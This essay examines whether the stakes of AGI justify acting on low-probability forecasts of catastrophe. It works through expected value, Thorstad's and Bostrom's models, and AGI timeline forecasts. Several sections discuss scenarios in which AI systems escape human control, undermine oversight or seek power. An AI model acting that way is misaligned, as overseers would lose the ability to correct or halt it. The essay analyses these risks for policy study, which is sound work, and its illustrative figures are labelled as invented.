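# Do the extreme stakes of AGI justify acting on low-probability forecasts of catastrophe?

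## The argument from stakes and the objection to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody knows exactly when AGI will arrive or whether people will be able to control it, yet governments, companies and donors have to decide now how much to spend preparing for it. The argument from stakes is that the possible outcomes, from near-utopia to human extinction, are so large that a forecast of early AGI should change those decisions even if it is unlikely to come true. The overconfidence objection is that people's estimates are least reliable when the stakes are extreme, so such forecasts deserve more suspicion than ordinary ones.

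### AGI, control, timelines and expected value

Definitions of AGI require different levels of ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring AI systems with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. This is a lower standard than skilled work in nearly every field, since few well-educated adults could do the work of both a tax lawyer and a structural engineer. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of AI, reserves the higher term "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. Any ASI would also count as AGI, so AGI by a given year is at least as probable as ASI by that year.

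Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it when it acts in unwanted ways. In their loss of control scenario, one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control more broadly, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. AGI is controllable, then, if people can direct and correct its conduct, and uncontrollable otherwise. Controllable AGI is not necessarily beneficial, since a dictator could have perfect control of it. Neither definition of lost control mentions extinction, which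 would be a further step.

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. People with short timelines expect it within a few years, though if pressed, most would give probabilities spread over many years instead of a single date.

Expected value is a way of comparing actions whose results are uncertain. For each possible outcome one multiplies its value by its probability, and then adds up the products:

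expected value = (probability of outcome 1 × value of outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × value of outcome 2) + …

A one in ten chance of saving 100 lives has an expected value of 10 lives, the same as saving 10 people for certain. This figure is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is not a prediction, because the person who takes the gamble will save either 100 people or nobody.

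### The argument from stakes

With these terms the argument needs four premises.

1. Controllable AGI could make the future vastly better, and uncontrollable AGI could make it vastly worse, up to human extinction.
2. The probability that AGI arrives within a few years is not negligible.
3. What people do now can change which of these outcomes follows.
4. People should choose between actions by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability.

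From these it follows that even someone who thinks early AGI unlikely may have strong reason to act on the possibility.

The first premise's claim about bad outcomes has support from people who build the technology. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the statement's signatories. The statement contains no probability, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still sign it.

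The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell gives a deliberately minimal version of the argument in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026). He claims that ASI is only a matter of time, and that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years, by January 2031. He considers the stakes high enough that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive ASI. Even if AI advances without sudden jumps, people might gradually lose their power over events. Chappell counts a 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive as a credible near-term risk of disempowerment or extinction. Because nobody should neglect such risks, he concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures.

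Chappell's argument assumes less than the four-premise argument, but it has no premise that precautions would work. Chappell promises no utopia and, instead of expected value, uses a more modest rule against neglecting credible risks. The 1% is a minimum probability for ASI, offered to people who think the subject isn't worth discussing; by December 2026 many forecasters gave early AGI a probability that nobody would call low. A reader commenting as fergusq noticed the missing premise. The reader put the chance of ASI in any single decade far below 1%, but argued that even at 1%, safety work would be a poor use of effort, because plenty of people already do it and nobody can usefully study a technology that does not exist. Chappell replied that ASI is more likely in a decade of surprising AI progress than in most decades, but professed not to know enough about safety research to answer the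 objection to it. The third premise of the argument from stakes therefore needs its own defence.

The argument can also be made without relying on low probabilities, by starting from the premise that highly capable AI is likely this century. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2021 essay by Alex Flint that takes this approach. Flint adds that rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger and that uncoordinated, profit-driven deployment makes matters worse, and concludes that prudence demands precaution.

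In the abstract, philosophers dispute the fourth premise more than the others. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, asks how much one should give up for a tiny probability of an astronomically large gain. He rejects the most comprehensive form of the view that one should give up any finite amount, and also the most comprehensive form of its denial. The familiar test case is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet in return for an absurdly large and improbable reward. Whether AGI resembles the mugging depends on how small the relevant probability is, which in turn depends on which probability one means.

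### The overconfidence objection

The objection also has numbered premises.

1. The larger the stakes, the smaller the error in a probability that is enough to change the recommended action.
2. Forecasters get no feedback that would correct their estimates of an unprecedented catastrophe.
3. High stakes distort the judgement of the people who make the estimates and of those who use them.
4. So the product of such a probability and such a value is not a safe guide to action.

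The first premise is false in one sense. Overestimating a probability by a factor of 100 inflates the expected value by the same factor, whatever the stakes. But the stakes do change how probable success must be for an action to be worth taking. If an action uses resources worth C and would secure a good worth V, it is worth taking when the probability of success exceeds C divided by V. As V grows, this threshold falls, until the decision depends on distinguishing a probability of one in ten thousand from one in a million, which hardly anyone can do by intuition.

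In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that 1% and 0.01% both sound small to a policymaker. Yet with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would justify drastic measures such as halting AI development in a cost-benefit calculation. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no similar record exists for extinction by AI, and success at forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts tend to be too high, since people who believe AI could transform the world are the most likely to work on it.

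The objection depends more than it may seem to on the suspicion that unreliable forecasts are too high. An unreliable forecast can as easily be too low, and uncertainty alone does not reduce expected value, which depends on the average of the possibilities. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell 2025) argues that if a model that deserves 99% of our confidence implies low stakes and a rival that deserves 1% implies enormous ones, the rival still dominates the calculation unless some opposite possibility cancels it out. The objector therefore needs either evidence that the forecasts are biased upward or a decision rule other than maximizing expected value. Narayanan and Kapoor offer reasons to expect overestimates and set aside the reasons to expect underestimates, because they hold that those who want to restrict people's freedom bear the burden of proof.

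Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, asks in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* for very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, citing the high stakes. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this kind of argument in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He points out that strong claims about the distant future are easy to invent and that most of them must be very improbable, because they exclude one another. Chappell replied in a comment that people differ about which claims are implausible, and that no one's starting view is correct by default. Thorstad seems right that the stakes of a claim are no evidence that it is true. But Bengio's argument requires only that the stakes affect how much evidence one should want before acting or declining to act, and they do.

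Forecasts can still be useful even if the objection is right. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a complement to scenario planning and a way to hold forecasters accountable. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves welcome forecasts of measurable AI milestones.

### Four probabilities

Chappell has used the figure 1% for three different probabilities. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, it is the minimum probability that ASI arrives within five years. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, it is the credence given to some model on which the stakes are extreme. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell leans towards about 1% for an existential catastrophe of any kind this century, while admitting that such numbers are basically made up. Chappell keeps these three probabilities separate, but people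 who cite such figures in debate often do not, and there are at least four that need to be distinguished.

The probability that AGI comes early depends on technology, investment and time. A person can put it at 60% and not fear catastrophe at all.

The chance that AGI causes a catastrophe if it is built is a conditional probability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues divide the question about loss of control into three: whether AI systems have the capabilities to undermine control, whether they are disposed to do so, and whether their deployment gives them the access and permissions to do harm. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports "weak plausibility" for most subcomponents of such a scenario, and treats that as a reason to keep monitoring them. Headline figures usually combine the conditional probability with the probability that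 AGI arrives by a given date. For example, *The Problem* quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. That figure combines the chance that dangerous AI arrives in that period with the chance that it then kills everyone.

Of the probabilities involved, debates most often leave out the probability that a given action would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. A reader commenting on the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor uses an example to show why this matters. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth and everyone expected it to be deflected, the probability of extinction would be low, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the deflection was unnecessary. A low forecast may already account for the efforts that someone proposes to cut. The reader adds that the problem is worse with AI because companies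 make their systems controllable as a normal part of making them useful, so there is no clear picture of a world without precautions to compare with.

Multiplying these three gives the chance of making a difference, which is the probability that a particular action turns a catastrophe into a good outcome. This chance is never larger than the probability of the catastrophe, and is usually far smaller.

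Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed moves a risk estimate towards what one would believe without that argument. Suppose an argument implies that the risk of catastrophe from AGI is only 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the argument's own result. Chappell takes this point from a 2010 paper by Toby Ord and colleagues. It weakens the case for confident dismissal, but it can also weaken the case for alarm. If an argument implies a risk of 10%, but one is only 50% confident in it and would otherwise put the risk near zero, the overall figure falls to about 5%.

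### An illustrative calculation

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the probability of early AGI is 5%, and the probability that it kills all 8 billion people, if it comes, is 10%. The risk of losing everyone this way is 0.5%. A research programme would cut that risk by one hundredth of itself, from 0.5% to 0.495%. Its chance of making a difference is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000,

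and multiplied by 8 billion lives this comes to 400,000 lives in expectation. In 19,999 cases out of 20,000 the programme saves nobody from this catastrophe.

The wording is easy to misread. If the programme had cut the 10% figure by one percentage point, to 9%, instead of by one hundredth of its value, the answer would have been 4 million. The effect of larger mistakes is easy to tabulate.

| Mistake in the inputs | Corrected chance of making a difference | Lives saved in expectation |
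|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 20,000 | 400,000 |
| One probability 100 times too high | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| Two probabilities 100 times too high | 1 in 200 million | 40 |
| All three 100 times too high | 1 in 20 billion | 0.4 |
| Programme's effect 100 times too low | 1 in 200 | 40 million |

A probability cannot exceed 100%, so the 5% estimate for early AGI can be too low by a factor of 20 at most, and the 10% estimate by a factor of 10, but either can be too high by any factor. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that when people multiply several guesses with independent errors, the results tend to spread over many orders of magnitude. An error by a factor of 100 is plausible. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the 75th-percentile estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 among AI experts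 was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among expert forecasters.

Whether such a mistake matters depends on what else the money could do. If it would otherwise save 10,000 people for certain, the programme is forty times better on the original numbers, but less than half as good if one of the probabilities is 100 times lower. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the more general point that doubts about the likelihood of speculative future threats make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive.

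The invented figures are close to ones philosophers have defended. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, suggest 1 in 100,000 as a lower bound on a plausible probability that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the spending would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. If the probability estimate is 100 times too high, each life would cost $1.25 million.

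This argument assumes the programme helps. If it were as likely to raise the risk by one hundredth as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit would be zero, however many lives were at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions on AI development would probably increase the danger they aim to reduce. If so, their expected value is negative and becomes more negative as the stakes grow.

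## How much is at stake: extinction, utopia and the outcomes between

The calculation for the hypothetical research programme gave 400,000 lives because it counted only the 8 billion people now alive. A government would probably convert those lives into money to compare the programme with other things it could buy. Some philosophers would also count everyone who might ever be born. The results differ by many orders of magnitude, so two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do.

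### Living people, public money and all future lives

Counting living people is the least controversial way to measure the stakes, since hardly anyone denies that they matter. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley turn this count into a budget using the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

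They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. His 10% for AI is a 50% chance of human-level AGI by 2120 multiplied by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Together the three risks come to about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. That gives an average American roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Anyone who expects AGI within a few years would put more of the AI risk into this decade.

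Shulman and Thornley next propose spending less than $400 billion over ten years on precautions including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume this would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies convert lives saved into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of that benefit goes to Americans already alive.

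The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is the weakest number here. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand. That seems modest, but it is a judgement, not a measurement. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance, so the package could pass the test even if its AI component achieved nothing. At the same conservative prices, though, the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That chance of making a difference is small, but people buy insurance against less likely events.

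The third method produces the enormous numbers. *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers how many people could live if humanity settled space. Each year of delay in settling space would lose an immense number of possible lives, but extinction would lose all of them. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) sums up the earlier essay as showing that, if only the total matters, even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of a million years would lose a thousandth of it, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points.

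In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom quotes a claim from a 2013 paper by Bostrom that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. For that to be true, the future must hold at least 10 million billion lives. Haggstrom was already uneasy in a 2016 book that politicians might take the claim literally.

Much of the practical case for precautions doesn't need the third method. If Shulman and Thornley's estimates are roughly right, the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing, and even a selfish American should want it to. Two stronger conclusions do need the third method: that reducing existential risk matters vastly more than fighting poverty or disease, and that people now alive should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in that risk. Shulman and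 Thornley regard the second conclusion as a reason not to base government policy on the method. Such a policy might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and no democracy would keep it for long. They also argue that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

### Thorstad's challenge to astronomical value

David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that, for someone who counts all future lives, a higher risk of extinction does not usually make it more valuable to reduce that risk.

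Let v be the value of one century of human existence, and r the risk of extinction in each century, which never changes. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 4v, or four centuries, and at 0.1% it comes to 999 centuries. Someone who believes the risk is high and will stay high must also believe that humanity probably has a short future.

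Now suppose some action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and does nothing about later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. If humanity does survive, it will have had this century, worth v, and can expect v(1 − r)/r afterwards, which makes v/r in total. The action is worth

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v,

and the risk has cancelled out. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because the larger risk leaves more to prevent but less to look forward to. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one more century.

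If the risk is 10% per century and an action removes 1% of this century's risk, the gain is 0.01v, or the value of one year of human existence. That action cuts this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 8 million lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill everyone now alive. The result therefore casts doubt on the claim that such an action is worth more than almost anything else one could do, but not on the argument for protecting people living today.

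*High risk, low reward* also tests more generous assumptions. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times the present one, the gain rises to f × v/r. With a 20% risk per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same action is worth four and a half times as much as the present century. Without growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century at once, which no known policy could do, would be worth only five ninths as much. In all these versions, a lower estimate of the risk gives a larger gain. With quadratic growth and a risk of 0.2% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth almost 50,000 times as much as the present century.

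### If the danger passes

The obvious reply is that the risk need not stay the same. Ord and others think that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which it has the power to destroy itself and has not yet learned to manage that power. If the risk is r this century and falls to a much lower level s in every later one, a humanity that survives the century has a future worth v/s instead of v/r. The same action is now worth

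(f × r) × (v/s) = f × r × v/s.

With s at 0.01%, survival is worth 10,000 centuries. Removing 1% of a 10% risk raises the chance of survival by 1 in 1,000, so it is worth ten centuries. If the risk did not later fall to s, the same reduction would be worth one year. The gain also depends on the current risk r again, and is larger when r is higher.

This result holds only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the danger lasts for N centuries, humanity also has to survive the other N − 1, so nearly all of the gain is multiplied by (1 − r)^(N−1).

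| Risk per century after the danger passes | Length of the dangerous period | Worth of removing 1% of this century's 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| It never passes | Permanent | 1 year |
| 1% | 1 century | 10 years |
| 0.01% | 50 centuries | about 7 years |
| 0.01% | 10 centuries | about 390 years |
| 0.01% | 1 century | 1,000 years |

Thorstad examines three reasons why the risk might fall a thousandfold and stay there, and finds none of them good enough. Humanity might grow wiser, but nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by that much. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner implies, but that model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks that worry people most come from technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids but do little against engineered diseases or misaligned AI.

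In a footnote, *High risk, low reward* sets aside another reason to think the danger will pass, namely that AI itself might end it. Readers of Riley Harris's summary of the paper argued about this omission. One complained that AGI is the main reason most people believe the danger will pass, so the paper had missed its target. Another thought it fair to leave out an idea that was severely unproven and popular only "within a few subcultures", but later agreed that it deserved more than a footnote.

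The omission matters a great deal for the argument from stakes, because the argument's near-utopia is a world in which controllable AGI has solved problems that people could not. Bostrom expects such AI to help prevent wars, counter new bioweapons and protect civilisation in general. If it does so for thousands of centuries, preventing a catastrophe now secures an enormous future. If it only makes people richer while the risk stays at 10% per century, the gain drops back to about a year. Nearly all of the astronomical value therefore depends on the hope that controllable AGI makes the world permanently safe.

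Control over AGI would not by itself make the world safe. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger comes from the power superintelligence confers and the easier access it gives to dangerous technologies, whether or not any system escapes control. If thousands of groups each had an obedient AI that could design a lethal virus, the risk per century might rise. The version of the idea in Thorstad's footnote avoids this problem by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. That might work, but the outcome would then depend heavily on who or what that entity is.

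Still, the action in the example can be very valuable even if we aren't sure that the danger will pass. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, and otherwise it never falls, the action is worth about one century in expectation, a hundred times Thorstad's figure. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it is worth two years. The dispute over whether vast value can outweigh any improbability is pressing only for someone who thinks the chance of the risk falling is tiny. Thorstad has shown that a high risk of extinction does not by itself make preventing it astronomically valuable, but the model can't be used to estimate how likely controllable AGI is to end the danger.

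### When the prize is a reason to hurry

The possibility of utopia is a reason for caution, since extinction would forfeit it. But if AGI could bring utopia, delay would also be a loss. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers this tradeoff only for people now alive. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die, and about 170,000 people do every day.

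The simplest version compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. (The paper draws no sharp line between superintelligence and AGI, though its medical hopes seem to require the former.) Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

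(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold is 98.6%.

The model then allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Let p be the risk from launching today and k the rate at which research reduces it. People die at a yearly rate a = 1/40 before the launch and b = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

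(1/k) × ln[p(a + k)/(a − b)],

or zero if this is negative. Waiting pays as long as another year of research adds more to people's chance of reaching the long life than another year of ordinary deaths takes away. Some of Bostrom's results are:

| Risk if launched today | No safety progress | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
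| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 95% | Launch now | Wait 15.5 years | Wait 4.8 years |
| 99% | Never launch | Wait 15.9 years | Wait 4.9 years |

The delays depend on the assumptions. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, discounting future years by 3% lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. Making life after the launch twice as good reduces the wait to zero. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once AGI exists and before companies deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the real system. If so, the best plan is usually to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The old, the sick and the poor gain most from speed, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

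The model assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% of people each year. The real figure is about 0.8% (170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year), because most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. The model therefore exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. Using 0.8% in the formula lengthens the wait in the same case from eight months to almost eleven years. Eleven years is a little too long, since the death rate of the people now alive will rise as they age, but the wait would still be roughly a decade. With a risk of 5% falling by 10% a year, the answer is still to launch at once. The 97% threshold does not change either, as it depends only on the 40 years.

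Bostrom notes that x in that threshold can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 96% of people would then pass the test if the remaining 4% lived for 1,400 years, because 4% of 1,400 is 56, which is more than 40. Few people would find this acceptable. Adding up life-years treats a risk that everyone shares the same way as a sacrifice of most people for the rest.

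Haggstrom objects that the model misdescribes what people want. Haggstrom guesses, without survey data, that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom concedes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and the paper includes a version of the model in which extra years count for less and less. In the simplest model, without discounting, that adjustment would lower the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%, so anyone who would refuse a 1% risk must care about something that the model leaves out.

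Haggstrom's other complaint is that nobody should take such a gamble on behalf of humanity without the agreement of at least a solid majority, and that the paper does not mention consent. In the discussion under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answers a similar point by saying that one can analyse the odds of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient. This is a fair defence of calculating the odds, but it does not justify a company acting on that calculation alone.

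Most of the disagreement in that discussion concerned future people. One commenter pointed out that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity might well have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that the perspective may be only one part of a reasonable view, and that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that seems right. Thornley goes further in *A non identity dilemma for person affecting views* (2024), arguing against every version of the view that we may create people who would have good lives but are never required to.

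Whether delaying AGI is worthwhile depends heavily on whose lives count. A year's delay would deprive about 62 million living people of their chance of a very long life, so if only living people count, it has to cut the risk of extinction by roughly 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If all future lives count and the future could last a billion years, it has to cut the risk by only one part in a billion. High stakes alone therefore cannot settle whether to speed up or slow down. The answer also depends on how the value of the future varies with AGI's arrival date. Bostrom accepts that the analysis supports no particular policy by itself, and lists many ways in which a badly run pause could make matters worse.

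### Outcomes between extinction and utopia

The argument from stakes and Bostrom's simplest model both divide the future into a wonderful outcome and a fatal one. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They want researchers to focus less on the worst conceivable consequences and more on how AI is embedded in society, including who owns the infrastructure. Their findings do not rule out extinction, but their criticism does apply to the two-outcome picture, which leaves out most of the futures one could expect from any other technology.

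People might, for example, keep control of some systems but not others. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues from examples in nature that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. This argument holds only if both sides are powerful. Humans were indifferent to many of the species they drove to extinction, and an AGI far more capable than people might have as little reason to compromise. Even so, Bostrom considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone.

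Chappell suggests that people might also lose influence gradually, by handing over one decision after another until they could no longer take any back. Surveys often merge this outcome with extinction, even though extinction could kill 8 billion people and disempowerment might kill no one. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability to AI causing either human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment.

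If AGI can be controlled, a small group might control it and keep power indefinitely, since the group would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials or workers. Safety measures can make this more likely. Bostrom warns that a pause could shift AI work into the military, raise the risk of AI-assisted coups and create an enforcement system that drifts towards totalitarianism.

Finally, AGI might bring ordinary benefits, such as better medicine and higher incomes, without abolishing ageing. Much less risk would then be worth taking. If a successful launch adds 20 years to the average remaining life instead of 1,360, Bostrom's threshold for acceptable risk falls from 97% to 33%. If it adds five years, the same formula gives 11%.

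An example with invented numbers shows how these outcomes affect the calculation. Values are in quality-adjusted years of remaining life per person, and life without AGI is worth 40.

| Outcome | Value in years | Probability with two outcomes | Probability with six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Concentrated power | 30 | – | 10% |
| Partial control, with repeated disasters | 35 | – | 10% |
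| Gradual loss of influence | 40 | – | 20% |
| Ordinary benefits | 60 | – | 40% |
| Near-utopia | 1,400 | 90% | 10% |
| **Expected value** | | **1,260** | **178.5** |

The probability of extinction is the same in both columns, but the expected value and the value of preventing extinction both fall by a factor of seven from the first to the second. A precaution that moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to the other outcomes, in proportion, is worth 14 years per person in the first column and about two in the second. Other precautions become more important. Moving one percentage point from concentrated power to near-utopia is worth 13.7 years per person, but moving it from extinction to concentrated power is worth only 0.3. A safety programme that prevents extinction by giving a dictator control of AGI therefore secures very little of the possible benefit.

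Near-utopia still accounts for 140 of the 178.5 years, though its probability is only 10%. The extremes continue to dominate when middle outcomes are added, unless the extremes are also improbable. If near-utopia were impossible and its 10% probability were reassigned to ordinary benefits, launching AGI would be better than never launching it only if the risk of extinction were below about 19%.

When all future lives count, the value of a middle outcome depends mostly on how long it lasts. A dictatorship that fell after a century would be a tiny loss compared with a future of 10,000 centuries, however terrible it was for the people who lived under it. One that lasted as long as humanity could be nearly as great a loss as extinction. For this reason, Bostrom's standard definition of existential catastrophe, which *High risk, low reward* quotes, includes the permanent and drastic destruction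 of humanity's potential as well as human extinction. AGI could also make such a regime permanent, since the tools that protect a civilisation from war and disease for thousands of centuries could protect its rulers too.

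## How probable early AGI and catastrophe are

The argument from stakes addresses people who think early AGI is unlikely, which in 2023 included most AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. By November 2026, several well-known forecasters thought something similar was about as likely as not to happen before 2028. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe is a separate question, and estimates range from under 1% to 70%.

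### Dates for AGI

The most striking change came from the AI Futures Project, which in 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which exists once a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They all think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. It need not be AGI, since it might be unable to do other work, such as tax law. The second is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which they give a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Such AI would be AGI, so on their view AGI before 2028 is at least that likely.

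Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is a report on the pace of progress at Anthropic, published on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR spent eleven weeks reading internal data and interviewing staff, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It measured progress with an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. The score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since then, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before.

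Both numbers are uncertain. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions are, its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR itself describes the 80% figure as a guess. It also concluded that faster growth in the computing power used for training could not explain the change, but the public version of the report leaves out the evidence for this.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines only slightly, and even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as METR's estimate by November. They have since kept only the runs that match that estimate, and half of these reach the superhuman researcher by February 2027. This forecast deserves limited trust because it relies on the least expected runs of a model that has just failed.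 Simpler extrapolations of recent trends give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, so the forecasters' conclusion does not depend on those runs alone.

They have changed their minds before. Eli Lifland's median date for AI that beats top experts was 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 in January 2026, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. FutureSearch, a more conservative forecasting group, notes that three of the scenario's authors drifted towards its own later dates during 2025, and that two of them moved back towards earlier ones in early 2026. Honest forecasters should revise in both directions, but a date that can move by several years within a year is a poor basis for a plan.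 Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* advises planning for a wide range of dates instead.

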